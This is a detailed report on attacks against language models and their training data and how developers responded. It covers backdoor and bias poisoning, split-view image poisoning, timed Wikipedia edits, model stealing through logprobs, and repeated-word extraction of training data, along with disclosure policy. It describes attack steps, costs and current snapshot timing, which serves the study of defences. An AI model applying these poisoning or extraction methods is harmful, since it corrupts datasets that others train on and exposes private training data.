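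Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They set the poison as a percentage, so the token counts here are converted from their figures. A 65-million-parameter model that saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens favoured the attacker's company 9.5 percentage points more often than a clean model did. For a 709-million-parameter model that saw about 284,000 poisoned tokens, the difference was 11.1 points, although its dataset was 11 times larger. This fits the rule that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the dataset, at least before any fine-tuning.

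Tuning the models into assistants then removed most of the bias, and removed more of it from the larger models. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept 14%.

This is hard to reconcile with two other results. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, similar biases persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues was much stronger in larger models. This may be partly because a backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears, so clean training rarely affects it, while a general bias isn't protected in this way. The studies also used different amounts of text and different tuning data. It is still unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable, and none of these experiments tested a model close to the size of a frontier model. Commercial developers also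 often add a phase of training on especially high-quality text, and nobody knows how well poison survives it.

### Evidence from deployed models

Researchers planted the poison in all these experiments themselves, in models they had trained or fine-tuned for the purpose. The results therefore show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone has tried. Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks in two image datasets, but their search ended in August 2022, before most of the current interest in poisoning text.

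A successful backdoor would also be hard to find from outside. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger in nearly every test, so an outsider would have to guess the trigger to expose the backdoor. Souly and colleagues think defenders have one advantage, because the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poison.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers measure the risk in commercial models by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and reporting which ones remained at the end.

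## Which dataset maintainers and developers adopted the proposed defenses?

The maintainers of six image datasets published fingerprints that let users detect swapped images, and the most popular download program added a setting, off by default, that checks them. Wikimedia acknowledged that attackers could time edits to its snapshots, but it still takes the snapshots on a fixed date. It has since rebuilt its snapshot system for other reasons.

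### How a hash check stops split-view poisoning

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues recommended SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. Changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint as the first.

Split-view poisoning works because a dataset's list fixes only the address of each image. Adding hashes fixes the content too:

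1. When the maintainer adds an image to the list, they download the file and compute its hash.
2. They publish the hash beside the address and the caption.
3. Later, a user's program downloads whatever the address now serves and computes the hash of that file.
4. If the two hashes match, the program keeps the image. Otherwise it discards it.

An attacker who has bought the domain can still serve any image, but the program throws it away. The user is left without that image, just as if the domain had stayed expired.

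The maintainer has to compute the hash before an attacker takes over the image's address, ideally when first collecting the image. Some domains in COYO-700M had already expired on the day of its release. Nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, according to Carlini and colleagues, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If someone had replaced an image before that download, the replacement would now have a valid hash. The team's search of LAION-400M found no sign of such an attack, though it could have missed a small one.

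The check also relies on an honest maintainer. Someone who broke into the maintainer's systems could send certain users a different list with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording every address, caption and hash in a public log, so users could confirm they had all received the same list. Web browsers use similar logs to catch fraudulent security certificates.

### Six datasets added hashes

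The team wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets and proposed adding SHA-256 hashes. By the time the team presented the paper at a security conference in 2024, six datasets had the hashes. The table also includes three large datasets released after the team first posted the paper in February 2023.

| Dataset | Before the team's warning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M | No hashes | SHA-256 hashes of the images |
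| LAION-400M | No hashes | SHA-256 hashes of the images |
| LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi, LAION-1B-nolang | Hashes of the address and caption only | SHA-256 hashes of the images |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes | No change reported |
| VGG Face | No hashes | No change reported |
| FaceScrub, PubFig | Cryptographic hashes of the images | Already had them |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | Not yet released | Released without hashes |

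The three LAION subsets in the third row make up LAION-5B. Their earlier hashes could have given users a false sense of security, because a hash of an address and a caption shows that nobody has altered the list but doesn't verify the image at that address.

The link to the research is clear for these six datasets because their maintainers added the hashes after the team proposed them. The team also keeps its own backup of the hashes for datasets where it has the original images or something close to them.

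The three newer datasets are evidence against wider adoption. Each has between 276 and 375 million entries, of which 0.09% to 0.24% were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for $1,000. For MMC4-FF, that is about 37,500 images, compared with the 1,000 that the team's test attacks needed.

The conference's reviewers complained that the attack revealed no new weakness because it worked only where standard integrity protection was missing. Carlini and colleagues answered that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked this protection, and pointed to the three new datasets.

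### The check is off by default

A published hash protects users only if a program compares it with the downloaded file. FaceScrub and PubFig had published hashes years earlier, but neither came with an official download program, so users relied on third-party scripts. The team examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so automatically, while PubFig users had to run a second script.

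Users of the larger datasets were easier to reach, because one program, img2dataset, made about three-quarters of the requests the team logged. The team wrote a hash check for img2dataset. The program's changelog, *HISTORY.md*, lists the check under version 1.41.0, with thanks to Carlini and Georgios Smyrnis.

The hash check in *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021) is off by default, with `verify_hash` set to "None", according to the documentation for version 1.47.0. To turn it on, users have to specify which column of the list contains the hashes and the type of hash. The documentation recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe", but warns that it will also discard some good images that websites have slightly changed.

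By default, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image it receives and saves it with the image's other details. A user can later compare the saved hashes with the published ones without downloading the images again. Saving the hashes doesn't stop an attack, because the program records a poisoned image's hash in the same way.

Many lists have no hashes to compare, which is a practical reason not to make the check compulsory. The program could still look for a hash column and use it when there is one. Its developers have chosen a protective default in another case. Since version 1.39.0, the program has skipped images from websites that opt out of having their content used for AI, unless the user overrides this.

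### Most of the rejected images are harmless

The strongest argument against turning on the check is that it discards so much data. The team had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded them again from the same addresses in 2023.

| CC-3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online and identical to the original file | 1.1 million |
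| Online but changed | 1.8 million |

A user who turned on the check in 2023 would have kept a third of the original dataset and discarded 62% of the images they could still download.

Almost all the discarded images were probably harmless. When the team searched CC-3M for signs of an attack, it found only a domain squatter serving advertisements. Websites often resize or crop their images, save them in another format, or replace them with sharper versions. Each of these edits changes the hash, even if the image looks the same.

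The loss should be smaller for a new dataset, because websites have had less time to change their images. A maintainer could also recompute the hashes every year or so, which would recover many of the good images. But each recomputation would approve any image an attacker had swapped in since the last update.

LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional. Carlini and colleagues give the reason that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

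### Why perceptual hashes don't solve this

COYO-700M was released with perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints of how an image looks rather than of the file's exact contents. Resizing a photograph or saving it in another format barely changes its perceptual hash. A program could therefore accept any image whose hash is close enough to the original's, which would keep most of the 1.8 million changed images in CC-3M.

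This tolerance for harmless edits also helps attackers, because perceptual hashes are not designed to withstand someone trying to fool them. An attacker can make small changes to a poisoned image until its hash matches that of the image it replaces. Several research groups have shown that this can defeat perceptual hashes.

The check would still make the attack more work. In the team's test, the attacker served one photograph in place of 1,000 different images. With perceptual hashes, the attacker would have to alter the photograph separately for each of the 1,000 addresses. But a program could do this automatically, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack. They think a defense that keeps most of the good data will require a new idea.

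### DataComp uses the same kind of list

Distributing the images themselves would avoid the problem, but dataset maintainers still rarely do this at the largest scale. *Announcing DataComp* (Ilharco, 2023) introduced a successor to LAION-5B in April 2023, two months after the poisoning paper first appeared. DataComp distributes its largest pool, 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions, as a list of image addresses and text, and leaves the images under their owners' copyright.

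DataComp's users download images from websites that may have changed owners. The download script DataComp supplies uses img2dataset, so a hash check protects users only if they or the script turn it on.

Anyone who has already downloaded a dataset can reuse that copy to avoid any content swapped in later. But the largest DataComp pool takes up 450 terabytes, which few academic groups can afford to store for years.

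### Two proposed fixes for Wikipedia

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot that everyone downloads. Carlini and colleagues instead proposed two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots.

One proposed defense is to save the articles in random order instead of by number. The program might then reach an article 10 minutes or 20 hours after the attacker edits it.

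The team put the average time before someone reverses a malicious edit at 2.5 hours. If a snapshot takes 24 hours, the chance that a program reaches the article during those 2.5 hours is

2.5 / 24 ≈ 10.4%

so random order would protect about 90% of articles.

The remaining 10% is not directly comparable with the 6.5% of edits that the team expected to succeed under the existing system, because the 6.5% is a deliberate minimum and the 10% is based on an average. Attackers could time their edits to within about an hour, and 32% of malicious edits last longer than that, so a rougher but fairer comparison is that random order would reduce the attacker's success rate from roughly a third to a tenth. It would help less against someone who used many accounts to restore the same edit each time an editor removed it.

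The other proposal is to delay the release. Wikipedia would save each article, wait (for example, a day), and then apply any corrections trusted editors had made in the meantime. If a trusted editor removed a false claim a few minutes after the article was saved, the published snapshot would not contain it. Only trusted editors' corrections would count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

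About half of the reversals come within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the surviving share of malicious edits from about 50% to 10%.

Neither fix would help much with articles that few people watch, or in languages with few moderators. A plausible false statement could also survive any waiting period, because nobody would remove it.

### Wikipedia snapshots are still predictable in 2026

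Wikimedia's engineers have since built a new system for making snapshots, which they document on Phabricator, their public task tracker. In January 2026 they decided to publish the new files alongside the old ones and to produce both only once a month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). They planned to tell users that the new files were more stable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the aims as guaranteeing a level of service and retiring the old export. Neither task mentions poisoning.

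Wikimedia's snapshot dates are now slightly easier to predict. Wikimedia used to produce its database files on the 1st and 20th of each month but now produces them only on the 1st, according to an engineer in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*. An attacker gets fewer chances a year, but a poisoned snapshot stays the latest for a whole month instead of at most 19 days.

Whether an attacker can predict when the system will save a particular article depends on which file a developer uses. The old system still produces the file with the current text of all articles, and the engineers said in January that they had no plan to stop this. If the old system still works through the articles by number, an attacker could use the 2022 method, though someone would have to repeat the measurements to learn its current accuracy.

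According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, the new system collects edits from a live stream of changes. These edits feed a table of every page's current version, which Wikimedia updates daily and uses to produce snapshot files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. An article's number may therefore no longer matter. But this could make the attack simpler, because the attacker would have one deadline for all articles if the whole snapshot reflects the table at one moment.

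The original plan for the new system allowed up to two days between collecting the text and publishing it, which would have been enough time for the one-day review that Carlini and colleagues proposed. But the engineers set the two days as a limit on how late the files could be, and the plan includes no step for applying corrections.

Wikimedia also sells access to its content through Wikimedia Enterprise, which offers free monthly snapshots. According to its *Snapshot API* documentation, the free snapshots update on the 1st of the month and the daily update process starts at midnight UTC. The example timestamps are 00:47 for the German snapshot and 01:02 for the English one. If the service collects the text after midnight, an attacker would have to allow for only about an hour of uncertainty. In 2022, the team had to reconstruct the timing of the previous snapshot to achieve similar precision.

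### What developers can do with Wikipedia's data

Wikimedia Enterprise snapshots include information that could help a developer spot a malicious edit. Each article comes with the number of people watching it, any restrictions on who can edit it, and an estimate of how likely editors are to reverse the latest change. Wikimedia Enterprise recommends that companies training language models use these "credibility signals" to vet the text.

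Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says the signals are not filters or verdicts on whether an edit is good, so each developer has to decide how much risk to accept. In the documentation's example, the latest edit to the article on squirrels has a 39% chance of being reversed. A developer who rejected every edit with a risk that high would probably lose a lot of good text.

Developers could also apply the delayed-release fix themselves. Wikimedia publishes files with the full history of each page, including the time of each edit. Developers could take every article as it stood a day before the snapshot and leave out any edits that editors reversed between then and the snapshot. They would have to process far more data than a file of current articles contains.

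At least one recent training dataset was built from the official Wikimedia snapshots of March 2025 and includes only the most recent version of each page, according to its description, *Wikimedia*. If a malicious edit was live when Wikimedia saved a page, the downloaded version contained that edit, and only a later filter could have removed it.

### Common Crawl and companies' own crawls

Neither of the main defenses works well for Common Crawl's archive of web pages. A hash can prove that a developer's copy matches the one Common Crawl published, but a page poisoned before the crawl would be in both copies, and there is no earlier, trusted version to compare them with. Delaying the release wouldn't help much either, because most web pages have no volunteer editors to correct them in the meantime.

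Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could look for agreement between websites, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. But expired domains are cheap, and a strict rule would also exclude anything that appears in only one place, including much of the web's most useful writing. The team left the details to future work because they depend on how each developer processes the data.

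A company that runs its own crawler has the same difficulty as Common Crawl in deciding which pages to trust. If it keeps its list of addresses private, an attacker can't look up which expired domains to buy, but it still has to judge the pages it collects. Ordinary quality filters only partly protect against poisoning. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested rejected low-quality pages in general, so an attacker might get much more of the same text through by putting it on well-written pages.

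## Why did some attacks lead to changes and others not?

The three papers, together with the 2025 revision of the extraction paper, describe five attacks that somebody could have acted on.

| Finding | Who could fix it | What changed | Time taken | Flaw or exploit? | Evidence that the paper caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the last layer | OpenAI, Google | Limits on combining logit bias with logprobs | About three months | Attack costs more, flaw remains | Strong |
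| Repeated-word extraction | OpenAI | A filter on repetitive prompts | Four months or less | One exploit | Fairly strong |
| Extraction by fine-tuning | OpenAI | No known change | – | – | – |
| Swapped images (split-view poisoning) | Dataset maintainers, makers of download programs, users | Hashes for six datasets and an optional check | Unclear, but done by 2024 | Removes the flaw for users who run the check | Strong |
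| Timed Wikipedia edits (frontrunning) | Wikimedia | Neither proposed fix | – | – | – |

The evidence that an attack led to changes is strongest for the stealing attack. Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to it. Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same leak independently, write that OpenAI learned of it from Carlini's team. For the repeated-word attack, Nasr and colleagues thank OpenAI for its "collaboration in mitigating the vulnerability", and OpenAI's first filter covered the single-token repetitions that their paper emphasised. The poisoning team proposed the hashes that the six datasets adopted, and also wrote the optional check.

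### Six possible explanations

The next table compares four of the findings. It leaves out the fine-tuning attack because too little is known about how OpenAI responded to it.

| Possible explanation | Stealing | Repeated word | Swapped images | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation controlled the fix | Yes, at each company | Yes | No | Yes |
| The fix cost ordinary users little | Mostly | Yes | Publishing hashes: yes. Checking them: no | Probably |
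| Researchers showed it on a live product and the owner confirmed it | Yes at OpenAI | Yes | Partly | No |
| The researchers set a publication date | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| An author worked at the affected organisation | Yes | No | Only for Google's two datasets | No |
| The flaw exposed the owner's own secrets | Yes | No | No | No |

A company that runs the only copy of a model can protect every customer at once, as OpenAI did by filtering prompts. No single party can protect every user of a list of web addresses, because the maintainer has to publish hashes and each user has to check them. But an organization with sole control may still not act. Examples are OpenAI with its fine-tuning service and Wikimedia, which has adopted neither fix for its snapshots.

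There is better evidence that responses depended on how much a fix would burden developers or users, because the image datasets allow a comparison in which the flaw was the same and only the burden differed. The maintainers of six datasets published hashes, which takes some computing time but takes nothing away from users. Checking the hashes would discard 62% of the CC-3M images that are still online, and the developers of the main download program left the check off by default. OpenAI's responses also fit this explanation. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot to repeat a word forever, but many customers pay for fine-tuning, and the researchers thought that blocking their fine-tuning attack might require significant changes to the service.

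Wikipedia is harder to explain this way. Carlini and colleagues called their proposed defences low-overhead, and a day's delay would hardly matter to someone who downloads a monthly file. The burden on whoever has to do the work may matter more. Wikimedia's engineers would have to build and run the review step, while most of the benefit would go to companies that train models. This explanation fits, but it is an adjustment made after seeing the result.

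Google changed its API before OpenAI did, even though the team published no measurements for Google's PaLM-2. This suggests that a company may act without first seeing its own product attacked. Acknowledging a flaw does not always lead to a fix. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot weakness, and three companies acknowledged the book-extraction report from Ahmed and colleagues, but the book-extraction method still worked on some systems when the 90 days ended.

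Deadlines may affect when a company acts more than whether it does. Carlini and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI both acted only once the 90-day disclosure period had ended, which suggests that both were working to the deadline. But when Dropbox reported a variant, OpenAI extended its filter in five days, so it could move much faster when the repair was small.

Having an author inside the company may help. Most of the stealing paper's authors worked at Google, which could be why Google acted without a published demonstration. But an inside author isn't necessary. No author of the extraction paper worked at OpenAI when the paper came out, and the Dropbox engineers were customers. Of the six datasets that gained hashes, two came from Google and four from LAION, a German non-profit with no author on the poisoning paper. The six datasets therefore probably represent only two decisions.

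The evidence is mixed for the last and most cynical explanation, that companies protect their own secrets and neglect other people's data. OpenAI took roughly as long to respond to the stealing attack as to the leak of other people's text. Later events fit the explanation better, since OpenAI has withdrawn logprobs from some of its strongest models while researchers continue to extract memorized text from commercial models. But that difference may be technical, because a company can switch off a setting in a day and nobody has a reliable way to remove memorized text from a finished model. OpenAI also hasn't said why it withdrew logprobs. And leaked training data is partly the company's own problem, as the German ruling over song lyrics showed.

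### Why three papers can't settle it

The stealing attack meets all six conditions, at least for OpenAI, so the changes that followed it can't show which conditions mattered. The Wikipedia attack lacks at least three, so the absence of changes after it doesn't show much either. With six possible explanations and so few cases, several accounts fit every case in the table.

The cases aren't independent. Carlini, Jagielski and Tramèr worked on all three papers and presumably handled disclosure in similar ways. They also picked attacks they expected to work on well-known targets, so the papers provide little evidence of how companies treat an obscure report from a stranger.

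Comparing publishing hashes with checking them is more informative than comparing the papers, because most other factors are the same. However, two different groups made those decisions.

A larger sample would help separate these causes. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies of commercial language-model services, 52 of them mainly about attacks, by features such as the attacker's access and goal, but did not record whether the provider changed anything afterwards. Someone could start by adding that information to their data, along with the date of each report and the cost of each fix.

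### What would have happened without the papers?

The logit leak would almost certainly have become public in March 2024 anyway. Finlayson and colleagues collected outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February, before OpenAI changed its API on 3 March. Their method for recovering hidden probabilities improved on one that Morris, Zhao and colleagues had published in November 2023, before the stealing team sent out its notices.

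It's less certain that OpenAI would have restricted the API. The University of Southern California team thought providers didn't need to. But OpenAI kept its models' sizes secret and in 2023 had already stopped customers from combining logprobs with another setting, so it would probably have acted once it read about the leak. If so, the private warning mainly allowed OpenAI to restrict the API before instructions for the attack were published.

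The repeated-word attack differed in that other people, including Dropbox's engineers, had already seen the output it produces but missed what it meant. Milad Nasr found it by accident while working on another paper, and even he and his colleagues needed 20 days to recognise the output as training data.

OpenAI might not have found the problem on its own. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI tested gpt-3.5-turbo for privacy before launch, since its public description of GPT-4 includes a privacy analysis, but the standard test would have missed most of the memorized text. Somebody would probably have noticed the problem eventually, because anyone could have found a match by pasting a long passage of the model's output into a search engine. The paper may have brought the discovery forward by months or years, and there is no good way to tell which.

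Of the eight original image datasets that lacked cryptographic hashes of their images, six gained them after Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers. None of the three large datasets released after the paper had them. This rough comparison suggests that contacting maintainers directly had more effect than publication. The evidence is weak because the numbers are tiny, Google and LAION account for all six successes, and the makers of the newer datasets may never have seen the paper.

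### How much credit belongs to ETH Zurich?

The extraction paper has the clearest record of who did what, and it gives most of the credit for the attack itself to researchers at Google. Nasr discovered the attack, and he and Nicholas Carlini, both at Google DeepMind, ran the queries on ChatGPT. Carlini also collected the nine terabytes of web text, built the index and wrote the software that searched it. Florian Tramèr, the only ETH author, helped with experiments on why repetition makes a model behave as if a new document had begun. He was also one of six people who planned the paper's structure, and all ten authors helped to write it.

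ETH had a larger role in the other two papers. Daniel Paleka is the second author of the stealing paper, and Tramèr is the last author of both, a position often given to a senior researcher in computer science. This is weak evidence, because customs vary and an author list doesn't show who had an idea. Tramèr also led the 2016 work on model stealing that the stealing paper built on, but that was before he joined ETH.

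ETH's share of the work grew when the team revised the extraction paper. Javier Rando of ETH was a joint first author of the 2025 version, in which Nasr and colleagues added the fine-tuning attack. That attack is the one with no known fix, so ETH's part in the research differs from its part in the resulting changes.

People who wrote none of the papers deserve some of the credit for the changes. Breitenbach and Wood at Dropbox got OpenAI to extend its filter, and LAION's maintainers had to produce or adopt hashes for billions of images. Carlini and colleagues thank Joshua Achiam, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-4 report, for helping to write the code for one proposed defence.

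### What permission made possible

Carlini and colleagues could test their model-stealing attack on production models because OpenAI gave them permission. They say they chose their five targets because these were the only production models they could get advance permission to attack. OpenAI then checked their answers, so they could report that every recovered size was exactly right.

OpenAI gave the team permission but asked it to withhold the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, so the confirmed result was published without those numbers. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, but nobody confirmed it and it might be wrong. They wondered whether the other team had access to a more stable version of the API.

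Researchers who test a company's model without permission take a risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reported that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A company could respond to a breach by closing the researcher's account or suing. Some had already suspended accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A ban can do lasting damage because the researcher may need the same account for unrelated work.

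Longpre and colleagues also describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, and that those without connections might never hear back. This comes from informal discussions among the group's members and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. The stealing paper is at least consistent with it, since the team that got permission included an OpenAI employee, though it isn't clear from the paper whether he helped to arrange that permission.

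"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. To keep ordinary attackers from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or non-profit organisations decide which researchers qualify. Or it could keep control of the accounts itself and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop a company from closing an account.

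Researchers need more than permission. Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous testing often requires logits, a version of the model that doesn't change, and access to the model before its safety tuning. The fix for the stealing attack made logits harder to get. The extraction team also lacked access to the base model behind ChatGPT, which they thought might have been fairly easy to audit.

### Proposals for reporting flaws

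In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers, including some who had found the ChatGPT flaw, published a broader plan. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes the problem they wanted to solve. Some people post their attacks on social media, some tell one company about a flaw that affects many, and some stay silent because they fear a ban or prosecution.

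The plan has three parts, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025):

- Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy.
- Companies would offer legal and technical safe harbours.
- A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would keep a public record of known flaws and of what developers had done about them.

This would probably have changed little in the three cases, because the researchers already knew whom to contact. A better form would not have made Wikimedia adopt a fix for a weakness it had already acknowledged.

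The public record might have helped more. Outsiders learned how OpenAI had responded to the repeated-word attack mostly by trying the attack again. With such a record, Dropbox could have seen exactly what the first filter was supposed to block. The makers of the three later image datasets might also have found the warning about hashes there, if the centre had covered datasets and they had thought to look.

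*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a software tool that implements part of the plan, in July 2026. A researcher fills in at least six fields and can send the same report to several recipients. The developers estimate that sending separate reports to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They built the tool after comparing 12 existing reporting systems, which required different information and didn't share reports with one another. Zhu and colleagues still called it a demo, and it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

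The legal problem also remains. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. They noted that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which makes the lack of a reporting channel more harmful.

### Does publishing an attack help attackers?

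Each paper explains a working method and says what it costs, so an attacker has less to work out and knows the attack can succeed. The danger is greatest when the fix is partial. Anyone who read the extraction paper knew that OpenAI's first filter left the memorized text in the model. Dropbox found a way around that filter and reported it, but a criminal could have looked for one too and would not have reported it.

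Later papers can also weaken an existing fix. OpenAI's restriction makes the stealing attack expensive. Finlayson and colleagues then published a shortcut for attackers who have already mapped the subspace that a model's outputs occupy. For each new prompt, these attackers need to recover only as many logits as the model has hidden dimensions, and can calculate the rest. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, they need to recover about 25 times fewer logits. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that this undermined the case for relying on expense to prevent the attack.

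Carlini and colleagues answer, "This vulnerability exists whether or not we report on it", and say malicious people would probably find a simple attack too, citing Finlayson and colleagues as evidence that others could. They waited to publish until OpenAI and Google had defences in place, and argue that early publication lets developers build safer systems in future.

This argument is persuasive for the stealing attack, which a second team discovered independently and which threatened little beyond the companies' secrets. It's less persuasive for the repeated-word attack, since nobody else is known to have recognised the output as training data. A better argument for publishing that attack is that it helped defenders, since Dropbox's engineers understood their own strange results only after reading the paper.

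Secrecy also has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers who are unsure what they may publish sometimes share results only with close contacts. Others then can't check the work, and the public may learn of a serious flaw late.

The decision to publish is hardest to defend for the Wikipedia attack. The researchers published a method for predicting when Wikimedia would save each article before Wikimedia had adopted either fix, and it has still adopted neither. They warned Wikimedia first and made no malicious edits, but an attacker could learn from the paper before a defence was in place. In favour of publishing, the snapshot schedule was already public, and developers who train on Wikipedia can protect themselves only if they know about the problem.
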